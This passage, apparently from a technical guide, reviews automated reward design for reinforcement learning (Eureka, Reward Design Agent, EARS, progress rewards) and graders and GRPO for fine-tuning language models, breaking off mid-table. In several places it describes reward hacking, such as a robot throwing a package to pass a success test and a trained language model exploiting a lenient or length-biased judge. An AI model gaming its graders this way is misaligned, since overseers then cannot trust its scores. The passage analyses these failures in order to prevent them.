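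One of the published examples is a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first version added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so the hand would have earned more by keeping its fingers away. The revised version replaced this with a term that is highest when the fingers are close. It also gained a component called "angular velocity penalty", which is zero up to a speed of 0.5 and above that subtracts

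0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

This comes to about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so the hand loses almost nothing by spinning the object very fast. The formula does nearly the opposite of what its name suggests. It may still have helped on the task metric, but anyone reviewing this kind of code has to check the formulas as well as the names.

### Comparison with human-written rewards

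Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks. Nine came from the robot simulator Isaac Gym and included walking, hovering and opening a cabinet. The other 20 used a pair of robot hands, for example to throw an object from one hand to the other. The tasks came with rewards written by their designers, who were active reinforcement learning researchers. According to the paper, Eureka's rewards outperformed these on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

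The 83% seems to include ties. Elsewhere the paper reports that Eureka's rewards did at least as well as the human-written ones on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 hand tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

Eureka also had the advantage of choosing its reward function from up to 400 candidates using the same metric that decided the comparison, while the human-written rewards were fixed in advance and may have served other aims too, such as smooth movement. The human-written rewards had a different advantage, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for them. The results show that a large automatic search can match or beat an expert's reward function on a known metric. They are weaker evidence that GPT-4 understands reward design better than the experts do, especially since its first-round rewards did worse than theirs on average.

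Revision was more useful than extra first attempts. Two rounds of 16 candidates produced better rewards than a single round of 32.

Eureka can also start from a reward function that a person has written. On the hand tasks where the researchers tested this, the result was better than both the human-written reward and the one Eureka wrote from scratch, even when the human-written reward was poor. They suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. The Hungry-Thirsty study's results are consistent with this. A practitioner who already has a rough draft therefore has good reason to give it to the language model.

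### What the person still supplies

Eureka needs a simulator in which policies train quickly. With Isaac Gym, one search took less than a day on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs. If an agent needs ten days of training, as in Gran Turismo 7, 400 runs in sequence would take about 11 years.

The simulator also has to provide every quantity the reward should depend on. Eureka instructs GPT-4 to use only variables that are in the environment code. If a warehouse simulator does not record damage to pallets, the language model cannot write a penalty for it.

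The third requirement, a task metric, is the hardest to supply for someone who cannot yet say exactly what they want. For most of the hand tasks, the metric was a yes-or-no test, such as whether an object was within a set distance of its target. For a running humanoid robot, it was forward progress. Because the metric is used to pick the winner in every round, any flaw in it affects the final reward function. If the warehouse manager's metric is pallets delivered per hour, the search will favor a cart that scrapes pallets over a slower one that doesn't.

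The metric can outweigh even the written task description. The official description of the DoorOpenInward task is to close an open door, but the success test requires the door handles to be far apart. A reward function that followed the description would have scored zero and not been selected.

Eureka tested each candidate reward with only one training run, so luck may have affected which one won. The search also used a single learning algorithm, and the chosen reward may be overfit to that algorithm. The best few candidates therefore need the same retesting as hand-tuned rewards.

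### Looking at the behaviour as well as the score

An agent can satisfy a task metric through behaviour that nobody wanted. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated humanoid robot that was supposed to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. With a reward function from Eureka, the robot threw the package to the goal. The success test checked only where the package ended up, and Eureka's numerical records did not show how it got there.

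The Reward Design Agent adds a vision-language model that examines images of the robot's behaviour. The same model, GPT-5, does all the writing and analysis:

1. It divides the instruction into roughly five to ten subtasks and writes several reward functions, with components based on the subtasks.
2. Software trains a policy on each reward function and records three runs.
3. GPT-5 looks at images from each run, together with the values of the reward components. It gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains the score.
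4. The reward function with the highest average score goes through to the next round.
5. GPT-5 rewords a subtask if its description was too vague, then revises the code to correct the failures it found.

In one round of the package task, the robot leaned its torso against the box and pushed without a firm grip from both hands. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask a score of 0.5 and noted that the reward for moving the box had overshadowed the reward for touching it properly. It changed the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands, then multiplied the reward for moving the box by

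min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

Each contact value is between 0 and 1. Suppose the left hand scores 0.9, the right hand scores 0.1, and moving the box would otherwise earn 0.8. The movement reward is now multiplied by the lower contact value, so the robot earns only 0.08. If both hands scored 0.9, it would earn 0.72. The robot can no longer collect much reward for pushing the box with its body instead of its hands.

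This system still needs a simulator with suitable state variables. GPT-5 can also read the success test in the environment code and is instructed to include a large reward for passing it. The system differs in using the scores from the images, rather than the success rate, to choose which reward function to keep.

### How good the evidence is

Lee and colleagues compared the agent with Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same amount of training. Each search tried 20 reward functions for a ManiSkill task or 40 for a HumanoidBench task, far fewer than in the original Eureka experiments. A search still took 20 to 40 GPU hours per ManiSkill task and 240 to 360 per HumanoidBench task.

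The researchers measured the success rate with each benchmark's own test. To measure alignment with the instruction, they had another model, GPT-4.1, rate five videos of each policy from 1 to 5, four times per video. They then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Reward Design Agent | Eureka | Human-written dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, alignment | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
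| ManiSkill, success | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| HumanoidBench, alignment | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| HumanoidBench, success | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The agent had better alignment on both benchmarks but a lower success rate on HumanoidBench. Across the 16 tasks, Eureka had the higher success rate on five, the agent on four, and they tied on seven. The averages hide some large differences:

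| Task | Alignment, agent | Alignment, Eureka | Success, agent | Success, Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a package | 0.67 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Plug in a charger | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Insert a peg | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Stack cubes | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Go through a door | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shoot a basketball | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The basketball result casts doubt on the alignment scores. GPT-4.1 was instructed to give the top rating only to videos in which the robot achieves every goal, yet it gave full marks to the agent's policies, which never passed the benchmark's success test. Lee and colleagues report that in this task the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it.

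The basketball task has a large effect on the average. Without it, the agent's alignment on HumanoidBench is 0.60 and Eureka's is 0.46, so the gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14. If the agent had scored 0 on basketball, its average over the four tasks would have been 0.45, slightly below Eureka's.

The charger task suggests a similar problem. The agent's policies also received full marks for alignment there, but plugged in the charger only 67% of the time. The success test allows an error of 5 millimetres, which may be hard to see in a video.

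The paper does not report any human check of the scores. To reduce bias, the researchers judged the results with a different model from the one that wrote the rewards. But the agent had chosen its reward functions using a vision-language model's assessments, so a judge of the same general kind may make the same mistakes. A simple test would be to have people rate a sample of the videos without knowing which method produced them.

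The package result is more convincing than the averages because the difference between throwing a box and pushing it is easy to see. Another experiment supports the use of images. On the package and charger tasks together, Eureka had an average alignment of 0.31, which rose to 0.35 when each round continued training from the previous best policy. Adding image analysis raised alignment to 0.82, and success rose from 0.55 to 0.83.

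There is less evidence that dividing the task into subtasks helps. In the same experiment, it raised alignment only from 0.82 to 0.84, and success from 0.83 to 1.00. But in the main results, the full system, which uses subtasks, also averages about 0.83 success on these two tasks. Each task had three training seeds, so one failed seed could account for the whole difference in success.

### Letting people give the feedback

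A person can take the place of the vision-language model. Ma and colleagues tried this with the running humanoid, because forward progress does not measure whether a gait looks natural or safe. In this version, GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round, and a person watched the trained robot and described in everyday language what should change. This description replaced the automatic record.

The researchers then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of this robot and one of the robot trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. The students knew varying amounts about reinforcement learning and were not involved in the project. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, although it ran slightly slower.

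This is encouraging, but the students only compared two finished robots on one task. They did not write any of the comments, so the study does not show that a warehouse manager could improve a reward function this way.

Text2Reward (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also lets people improve the code by giving written feedback on the behaviour they see. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) regard this dependence on people as a limit on how far such methods can scale. That objection is reasonable if a reliable task metric exists, but without one, someone has to judge the behaviour anyway.

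In In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL), people choose between videos instead of writing comments, and the language model uses their choices to revise the reward code. Choosing is easier than explaining, and it removes the need for a task metric because the person judges the results. But a choice carries less information than a comment. If the manager prefers a cart that is both slower and steadier, her choice doesn't show which quality she liked, whereas a comment such as "it takes the corners too fast" identifies the problem.

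Both kinds of feedback need far fewer judgements than learning a reward from short clips, because each judgement covers a whole trained policy. However, the person has to wait for each round of training to finish, and picking the best of 16 policies means watching at least 16 videos. A practical compromise is to have software discard the policies that clearly fail and show the person the few that remain.

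### Making better use of each training run

Two systems from 2026 try to get more out of a limited number of training runs. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, argue that Eureka discards useful information because it carries only the best candidate into the next round. A weak reward function may need just one change to become a good one. RF-Agent therefore keeps all its candidates in a tree, where each branch is a series of revisions, and decides which one to revise next using

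priority = score + λ × (√(2 log(N + 1) / n) + v)

- score is the candidate's result on the task metric, including the results of its revisions, rescaled to between 0 and 1
- n is the number of times the search has visited this candidate, and N is the number of visits to the one it came from
- v is based on the language model's own estimate of how promising the candidate is
- λ (lambda) sets the weight on exploring, and falls as the search goes on

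Suppose one candidate has a score of 1 after ten visits, another has a score of 0 after one visit, and N is 11. Without v, their priorities are 1.70 and 2.23 when λ is 1, so the search tries the second candidate. When λ has fallen to 0.5, the priorities are 1.35 and 1.11, so the search returns to the first. The estimate v matters mostly at the start, when nearly every candidate may have a success rate of zero.

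RF-Agent also varies how the language model revises a reward function. The model can change the function's structure or only its weights, borrow components from a successful candidate, review the sequence of changes that led to the current version, or write a deliberately different function.

When a language model rewrites a whole reward function, it can lose a component that was working. MLREF, the system from Liu and colleagues, addresses this by storing components separately in a shared pool. Each reward function is a weighted sum of components from the pool, and the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite components. If every new version performs well below the best so far, the software returns to the previous pool.

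MLREF weights each reward component using both the language model's assessment and the component's correlation with the task metric during training. This correlation can be misleading, since a component's value may rise only because the robot got better at the task, even if the component didn't help the robot learn.

Liu and colleagues compared the three systems on 17 tasks, with about 80 training runs each per task:

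| | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on 7 locomotion tasks (human-written reward = 1) | 2.14 | 2.63 | 3.29 |
| Average success on 10 manipulation tasks | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Tasks on which it came first | 8 | 3 | 6 |

MLREF had the best averages, but Eureka, the oldest system, came first on the most tasks. MLREF's lead in manipulation depends heavily on one task, lifting a pot with two hands, where it succeeded 93% of the time and Eureka 57%. Without that task, MLREF averages 0.68 and Eureka 0.67. Eureka's results also varied more from round to round than MLREF's, but a bad round only wastes training time, because Eureka returns the best reward function from any round.

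The choice of language model affected performance more than any of MLREF's mechanisms did. On three tasks, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o cut average performance to 41% of the full system's. Removing the steps in which the model reflects on the task and the results cut it to 53%, and removing the component pool cut it to 73%. A practitioner may gain more from switching to a better language model than from adopting a more elaborate search.

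### Writing a measure of progress instead

A long task is hard to capture in a single reward function, so Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, have the language model write something simpler. In a single reply, it lists the subtasks, writes code that works out which subtask the robot is on, and writes a function Φ that measures overall progress. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

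γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + a bonus if the task is complete

The first two terms are potential-based shaping, with progress as the potential, so in principle a mistake in the progress function cannot change which policy is best. The person has to supply a reliable test for completion, but the method does not need repeated training runs to choose among candidates.

The researchers also tried using progress itself as the reward. Success rose at first and then fell while the total reward kept rising, probably because the robot could collect reward by staying close to completion. At 90% progress, it would earn 0.9 on every step, which adds up to 90 over an endless run with a discount factor of 0.99. Under the shaped reward, staying at 90% earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 per step, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. The language model had made the same mistake as most people in Hungry-Thirsty, and the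 shaping formula corrected it.

Zhang and colleagues report success rates of nearly 100% on two of the harder robot-arm tasks, compared with less than 15% for the other methods they tested. One of those methods was Text2Reward, but the description of the set-up doesn't mention any rounds of human feedback, so Text2Reward was probably not tested at its best.

Progress rewards suit tasks that have clear stages and a reliable test for completion. These rewards would not have stopped the humanoid from throwing the package, because a throw that reaches the goal passes the test. To rule out throwing, the practitioner would have to require continuous contact in the success test or add a separate penalty for losing contact.

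## Learning a reward from comparisons of imagined outcomes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS) to learn a reward function before any policy has run. A person or a language model compares made-up outcomes, and the software learns the reward from the answers. The method is meant for cases such as a health ministry that wants software to recommend lockdown rules but cannot impose bad policies on the public just to collect examples. Other approaches are not much use to the ministry, because a code search like Eureka needs many training runs and people can compare clips only of behaviour that a policy has already produced. With EARS, the practitioner still has to train a policy afterwards, but only once if the reward is right.

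DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* describes an earlier method that also uses made-up behaviour. In that method, a model trained on random runs or safe demonstrations generates the behaviour, and the user assigns rewards to it. EARS doesn't need any runs, but as a result nothing keeps its outcomes realistic.

### Two language models choose the features

EARS starts with a short description of the task and code listing what the system can observe. The user can also describe what she wants. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then plays both the stakeholder and the facilitator in a scripted conversation. In that conversation, it lists objectives that people might have, drops those that software could not calculate from the observations, and writes a Python function for each of the rest. For a pandemic, the resulting features might include the share of the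 population in critical condition and the strictness of the current rules.

The model also estimates a range for each feature's total over a run. A feature that ranges from 0 to 1 at each step can total anywhere from 0 to 192 over a 192-step run. A feature that records a one-time event, such as a patient's death, can total only 0 or 1.

The later comparisons can only be used to weigh features identified in this conversation. A language model plays the stakeholder, and its replies are only a guess at what people care about, so the real stakeholder should read the list of features before anyone collects answers.

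### Three questions about a pandemic

An imagined trajectory in EARS is a list of totals, one per feature, without daily details. The software draws each total at random from its range, and the user chooses the better of two lists.

Suppose there are only two features, critical cases and days of lockdown. Both have negative weights, and only the ratio between the weights affects how outcomes rank. Let k be the number of extra lockdown days a health official would accept to prevent 100 critical cases. She answers three questions:

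| First outcome | Second outcome | Her choice | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 cases, 60 days | 900 cases, 10 days | First | k is above 10 |
| 300 cases, 100 days | 500 cases, 20 days | Second | k is below 40 |
| 200 cases, 120 days | 600 cases, 20 days | First | k is above 25 |

In the first question, she accepts 50 more days of lockdown to prevent 500 cases, so 5k > 50. In the second, she rejects 80 more days to prevent 200 cases, so 2k < 80. In the third, she accepts 100 more days to prevent 400 cases, so 4k > 100. Therefore, k must be between 25 and 40. Weights of −1 per lockdown day and −0.3 per case, which make k equal to 30, fit all three choices. If each further question halved the range, ten more consistent answers would make it about a thousand times narrower.

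Since the reward is a weighted sum, the software can use the same weights at every step, and the daily rewards add up to the weighted totals that the official compared. This is true only without discounting, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculate returns without it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a case on the last of 192 days counts about 15% as much as one on the first. Lockdowns come before the cases they prevent, so training with this discount factor would make them less attractive than the official's answers imply.

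### Choosing the next question

The two outcomes in a question differ in at most two features, and the software sets all the others to zero. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect this to make the choice easier, though they did not test it. The zeros don't affect the arithmetic, because features with equal totals cancel out in a weighted sum, but they may affect a person's choice. The official might accept a longer lockdown to prevent 100 cases if the hospitals were already full, but she would never get a question about that situation.

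To find an informative question, the software samples many candidate outcomes and picks the pair for which the user's preference is hardest to predict. If it assumes the answers are error-free, it picks the pair on which the sets of weights consistent with all answers so far disagree most.

Suppose the official has answered only the first two questions, so k is between 10 and 40, and a lockdown day has a weight of −1. For the third question, the first outcome's return minus the second's is 4k − 100, which ranges from −60 to 60. The first outcome has the higher return for some remaining values of k and the second for others, so the question gets a score of 120, the width of that range. If the choice were instead between 100 fewer cases and 50 fewer days of lockdown, the difference would be k − 50. This is negative for every remaining k, so the software can already predict the answer and gives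 the question a score of 0.

However, a single mistake can be permanent. If the official misread the second question and k is really 60, the software will treat every question about ratios above 40 as settled, so her later answers can only move the estimate up towards 40.

EARS can also allow for mistaken answers by using the Bradley–Terry formula. In that case, it trains ten small reward models and picks the pair on which their predictions vary most, much as Christiano and colleagues did with clips. It then fits one set of weights to all the answers.

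How much the answers reveal also depends on the ranges the language model guesses. In one of the test rewards, having 1% of the population critically ill is as bad as the strictest lockdown. If the model guesses that the critically ill share could average anything from 0 to 100%, the difference in lockdowns would outweigh the difference in illness in only about one random pair in 300, and nearly every answer would show only that illness is bad. If it guesses 0 to 5%, the difference in lockdowns would outweigh the difference in illness in about one pair in 16.

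### The test tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulated tasks from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which used them to study reward hacking. Each task has two reward functions, and EARS had to recover each in turn.

| Task | One reward function | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Set lockdown rules over 192 steps | **Political:** penalises critical illness, strict rules, changing the rules, and tightening them when infections are low | **Non-political:** the same without the last penalty |
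| Give insulin to a diabetes patient over 5,760 steps | **Health:** penalises unhealthy blood sugar and insulin use | **Cost:** penalises spending on insulin and on treating low blood sugar |
| Control automated cars that merge onto a highway over 300 steps | **Mixed:** rewards driving near a target speed, penalises short gaps and harsh acceleration, and gives 0 for a collision | **Speed:** the average speed of all vehicles |

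Both insulin rewards also have an enormous penalty for the patient's death.

The score was the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from Muslimani and colleagues, which measures how closely two rankings of runs agree. The researchers calculated it on 500 runs per task that they had saved while training policies on the true rewards.

### Asking for the whole reward at once

When trial runs are impossible, the main alternative is to have a language model write the reward code in one attempt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with three prompts. The first contained only the task and the observations. The second added a realistic description of the kind a careful stakeholder might write, with goals, things to avoid and rough priorities. The third replaced this description with a very detailed one, written by a language model that had seen the true reward code.

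Direct prompting often scored low even with the detailed description. It scored 0.21 on the health reward (0.16 with no description), 0.17 on the mixed traffic reward, and at most 0.14 on the political pandemic reward. But it scored 0.84 on the cost reward and a perfect 1.00 on the speed reward.

The descriptions may explain part of this pattern. The description of the political pandemic reward gives the correct trade-offs between the penalties, but not the infection level below which tightening the rules counts as unjustified. In the true reward, that level is 0.5% of the population, and a single unjustified tightening can be penalized as heavily as 100 steps of the strictest lockdown. A language model that guesses the wrong level could therefore misjudge many runs. The speed reward is just an average, so the model did not have to guess any part of it.

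Other studies also found that first attempts are unreliable. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that rewards written in one pass did worse on six robot-hand tasks, especially long or fast-moving ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents on small grid puzzles. In a puzzle with lava, agents succeeded 38% of the time with a reward written in one attempt and 64% with only the sparse reward for reaching the goal. In a puzzle with a locked door, success rose from 31% to 87% after the language model revised its code using results from short training runs.

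The most common faults were bonuses the agent could accumulate without finishing the task and misunderstandings of the simulator's code. But part of the improvement came from better instructions. When Wang and colleagues gave the one-attempt prompt a full description of the simulator's interface and warnings about typical faults, revision no longer had a statistically significant advantage in any of six comparisons. Someone who cannot do trial runs can still put this information in the prompt.

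### How well EARS recovered the rewards

In the most practical version of EARS, a language model reads the stakeholder's description and answers the questions for her. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave EARS and direct prompting the same descriptions. On the political pandemic reward, EARS scored 0.32 with the detailed description, compared with at most 0.14 for direct prompting. With the realistic description, neither scored above 0.43. These are the scores for the other five rewards, averaged over three attempts:

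| Reward | Direct prompting, realistic description | EARS, realistic description | Direct prompting, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-political pandemic | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, mixed | 0.27 | About 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

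The clearest gain was on the health reward, where EARS put about 92% of pairs of runs in the right order, compared with 60 to 64% for direct prompting, ignoring ties in both cases. Both methods had the same information, so comparing outcomes seems to have helped here. Most of the other differences are small, given that the results are averages of three attempts.

With the realistic description of the mixed traffic reward, EARS did worse than direct prompting and ranked outcomes no better than chance. In that description, safety comes first and the goal is a "sweet spot" between speed, smoothness and distance. The true reward gives short gaps only a tenth of the weight of the other terms, so a language model that followed the description literally would probably give short gaps too much weight. But EARS still scored only 0.20 with the detailed description, which includes the correct ratio.

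Labeling also took many more language-model calls than direct prompting. The model answered each question three times and the software kept the majority answer, so 1,000 comparisons required 3,000 calls.

### Labels from the true reward

In another test, the labels came from the true reward instead of a language model. EARS received either 1,000 labels without errors or 2,000 with random errors. With the 2,000 noisy labels, it scored 0.73 on the political pandemic reward, 0.94 on the non-political one, 0.74 on health, 0.71 on cost, and 0.90 on speed, where the 1,000 error-free labels gave the same score. Direct prompting did better on cost and speed when it had the detailed description.

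These scores probably overstate how well EARS performs. The true reward needs step-by-step data, but an imagined outcome contains only totals, so the researchers needed a formula that worked from totals. They fitted it to the true ranking of the same 500 runs they later used for scoring, so the labels contained information about the test. The results with a language model as labeller don't have this problem.

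Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also report that EARS needed no more labels than two methods that learned from real runs. This doesn't show that imagined outcomes are as informative as real ones, because the other two methods worked from raw observations instead of a short list of features. According to the paper's appendix, one of them joined all the steps of a run into a single input. For an insulin run, that input contains more than half a million numbers (96 observations at each of 5,760 steps).

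The features seem to account for much of EARS's success. When the researchers skipped the conversation between the two language models and drew imagined values for the raw observations, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on health and from 0.71 to 0.07 on cost. A fairer comparison would have given all the methods the same features.

### No people and no trained policies

No people answered questions in any of these experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether stakeholders can make sense of outcomes that could never happen. Because the software draws each total separately, it may produce a pandemic with no restrictions and hardly any illness, or one in which half the population is critically ill for months. An official can easily say which is worse, but when both outcomes are absurd, her answer may not reflect how she would decide in a real emergency. The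 number of questions is also a problem, because 1,000 comparisons at ten seconds each would take her nearly three hours.

The researchers also never trained a policy on a reward from EARS. They explain that training takes a lot of computation in these environments and that a ranking covers many kinds of behaviour, not just the best run. But the test runs came from policies trained on the true reward, so they may contain few examples of reward hacking. A policy trained on the learned reward could find behaviour that the reward scores too highly and that appears in none of the 500 runs. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often scored higher on a flawed reward and lower on the true one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) warns that a learned reward can fail when someone trains a new policy on it from scratch, and every policy trained on a reward from EARS would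 be a new one.

A high score also does not mean that the reward is a good one. In their work on repairing rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe automated cars that maximise average speed by blocking the on-ramp, which keeps the highway moving at full speed but stops anyone else from joining it. EARS recovered this average-speed reward almost perfectly. It also did well on the cost reward, which does not penalise high blood sugar unless the patient dies.

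EARS can use complicated features, but it combines them linearly, which limits the rewards it can express. Fifty critical patients a day for 40 days and 1,000 a day for two days each add up to 2,000 patient-days. If the only feature for illness is that total, no weight can distinguish a manageable outbreak from one that overwhelms the hospitals. A feature that counts patients above hospital capacity would solve this, but one of the language models or the stakeholder has to propose it.

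As with any machine labeller, a practitioner should compare a sample of the language model's answers with the stakeholder's before training. Records such as lockdown decisions from past outbreaks can provide more realistic ranges for the totals, and the stakeholder can rank real cases from them to check the learned reward.

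## Graders and rubrics for training language models

A practitioner who fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further for a particular purpose) also has to write a reward function. The model's whole output counts as the trajectory, and a grader (a program or another model) usually gives it one score at the end. A model scored only once can't collect the same reward repeatedly by circling or standing still, which is how many rewards for carts and simulated creatures failed. The practitioner still has to decide what a good output is and find a way to measure it. A reward model trained on human comparisons can measure this, but it needs many labels, while a grader may need only a list of correct answers or a page of instructions.

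### Kinds of grader

*Graders*, part of OpenAI's fine-tuning documentation, describes the main kinds of grader. A string check tests either whether the output equals a reference answer or whether it contains one, and gives 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If the reference is "Paris", the equality test wrongly rejects "Paris, France", and the containment test wrongly accepts "London, Paris or Rome".

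Text similarity graders give partial credit for outputs that resemble the reference, which can be misleading because similarly worded texts may differ in meaning. OpenAI's sample code compares "fuzzy wuzzy was a bear" with the reference "fuzzy wuzzy had no hair". The sentences make different claims, but they score about 0.76 because they share most of their letters.

A Python grader runs any code the practitioner writes. For programming tasks, it can run unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the model's code works correctly. OpenAI gives a score of 0 if the grader crashes, so a bug in the grader looks the same as a wrong answer.

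Format checks test only how the output is laid out. They are useful mainly because other graders have to find the answer before they can check it. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a guide to the open-source training library TRL, includes an example check that gives 1 if the reasoning and the answer are each inside the right pair of tags. In the guide's test of this check, two outputs both solve their sums correctly, but only the one with tags scores 1. Hugging Face combines an accuracy reward with a format reward in its recipe for reproducing DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained to reason.

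A model grader, or judge, is a second language model that reads the output and returns a score. It can grade open-ended writing that no simple rule covers, but writing its instructions takes work. OpenAI recommends including detailed steps and examples of great, fair and poor answers in them.

Practitioners often combine several graders. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the worked example is a model that answers customers' questions about a company's security policy. It gives a verdict (yes, no or needs review) and a short explanation. A string check grades the verdict, a judge grades the explanation from 0 to 1, and each counts for half. The table compares this with multiplying the two scores, which OpenAI's formula field also allows:

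| Output | Half and half | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, perfect explanation | 1 | 1 |
| Right verdict, small omission in the explanation | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Right verdict, irrelevant explanation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict, perfect explanation | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the half-and-half rule, a good explanation fully makes up for a wrong verdict. Multiplying the two scores prevents that, but the model gets no credit for better explanations until it starts getting verdicts right. A compromise is to multiply the verdict by (0.5 + 0.5 × explanation), so a right verdict always earns at least 0.5 and a wrong one earns nothing.

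### Which tools are still available

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning may end sooner, because it works only with o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026. In mid-2026, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed o4-mini as generally available on Microsoft's cloud service and GPT-5 as in private preview.

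The open-source alternatives are in better shape. TRL accepts any Python function as a reward, so practitioners can rebuild most of OpenAI's graders in it. Brown's *Verifiers* (2025), a library for building training tasks and their graders, had a new release on 3 November 2026. Prime Intellect's *Overview* warns that the company will remove the library's original interface, so older tutorials may no longer work. In the current interface, practitioners mark each scoring function as a reward and can choose the judge model.

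These libraries use the word "rubric" loosely. In Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, which documents the OpenEnv library, a rubric is any reward built from small reusable parts. Researchers more often use the word to mean a list of criteria that a judge checks.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common way to train on these scores. It compares each output with others for the same prompt:

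1. The model writes several outputs for one prompt.
2. The grader scores each output.
3. The software calculates an advantage for each output, which is (score − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
4. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four outputs score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are the same.

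This removes one of the usual difficulties of reward design. The practitioner can multiply every score by ten or add five to each without affecting training, so only the graders' relative weights matter. But a trivial difference in score can influence training as much as a large one. In the security example, OpenAI tells the judge to give 0.75 to an explanation with "slight rewording that does not change meaning". If all four verdicts are right and two explanations are reworded, the totals are 1, 1, 0.875 and 0.875. GRPO then discourages the two reworded answers as strongly as it would discourage two wrong verdicts out of four.

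Random errors in the judge's scores tend to cancel out over many prompts, but if the judge consistently scores longer outputs higher, the model learns to write longer outputs.

TRL has two settings that reduce this effect. One divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts instead of each group, and the other doesn't divide at all. These are the advantages if the two groups above make up a batch:

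| Scores | Divided within each group | Divided across the batch | Not divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | ±1 | ±1.26 | ±0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | ±1 | ±0.13 | ±0.05 |

With either setting, the large difference has ten times the influence of the small one. Without division, however, the size of each training step again depends on the scale of the raw scores.

Hugging Face also warns that dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group can bias training by prompt difficulty. The standard deviation is 0.33 when one output in eight is correct and 0.5 when half are, so dividing by it increases the harder prompt's weight relative to the easier one by a factor of about 1.5.

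If every output for a prompt gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is one reason for OpenAI's rule that a model must already succeed at the task some of the time. It is also a reason to prefer gradual scores to pass or fail, as OpenAI recommends. But gradual scores are rarely all equal, so a judge's minor preferences affect training even when every output is good.

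GRPO can also penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour, which limits how much it can exploit a grader. TRL leaves this penalty off by default because several studies found that training works without it. A practitioner who relies on a judge with known weaknesses could reasonably turn the penalty on.

### Rubrics as rewards

Medical advice usually has no single correct wording, so a string check can't grade it. A judge can rate it from 1 to 10, but then the judge also chooses the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge a separate list of criteria for every prompt.

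The practitioner doesn't have to write these lists. A strong language model wrote them from reference answers, usually 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Gunjal and colleagues then tried two ways of turning the criteria into a score. In the explicit version, the judge decides whether the output meets each criterion, and the score is

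score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, pitfalls 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In the implicit version, the judge reads all the criteria and gives one overall rating.

The explicit formula allows an output to satisfy most of a rubric and still fail at its purpose. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child, and the rubric has four criteria:

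| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right dose (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Avoids recommending an unsafe medicine (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to measure the dose (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
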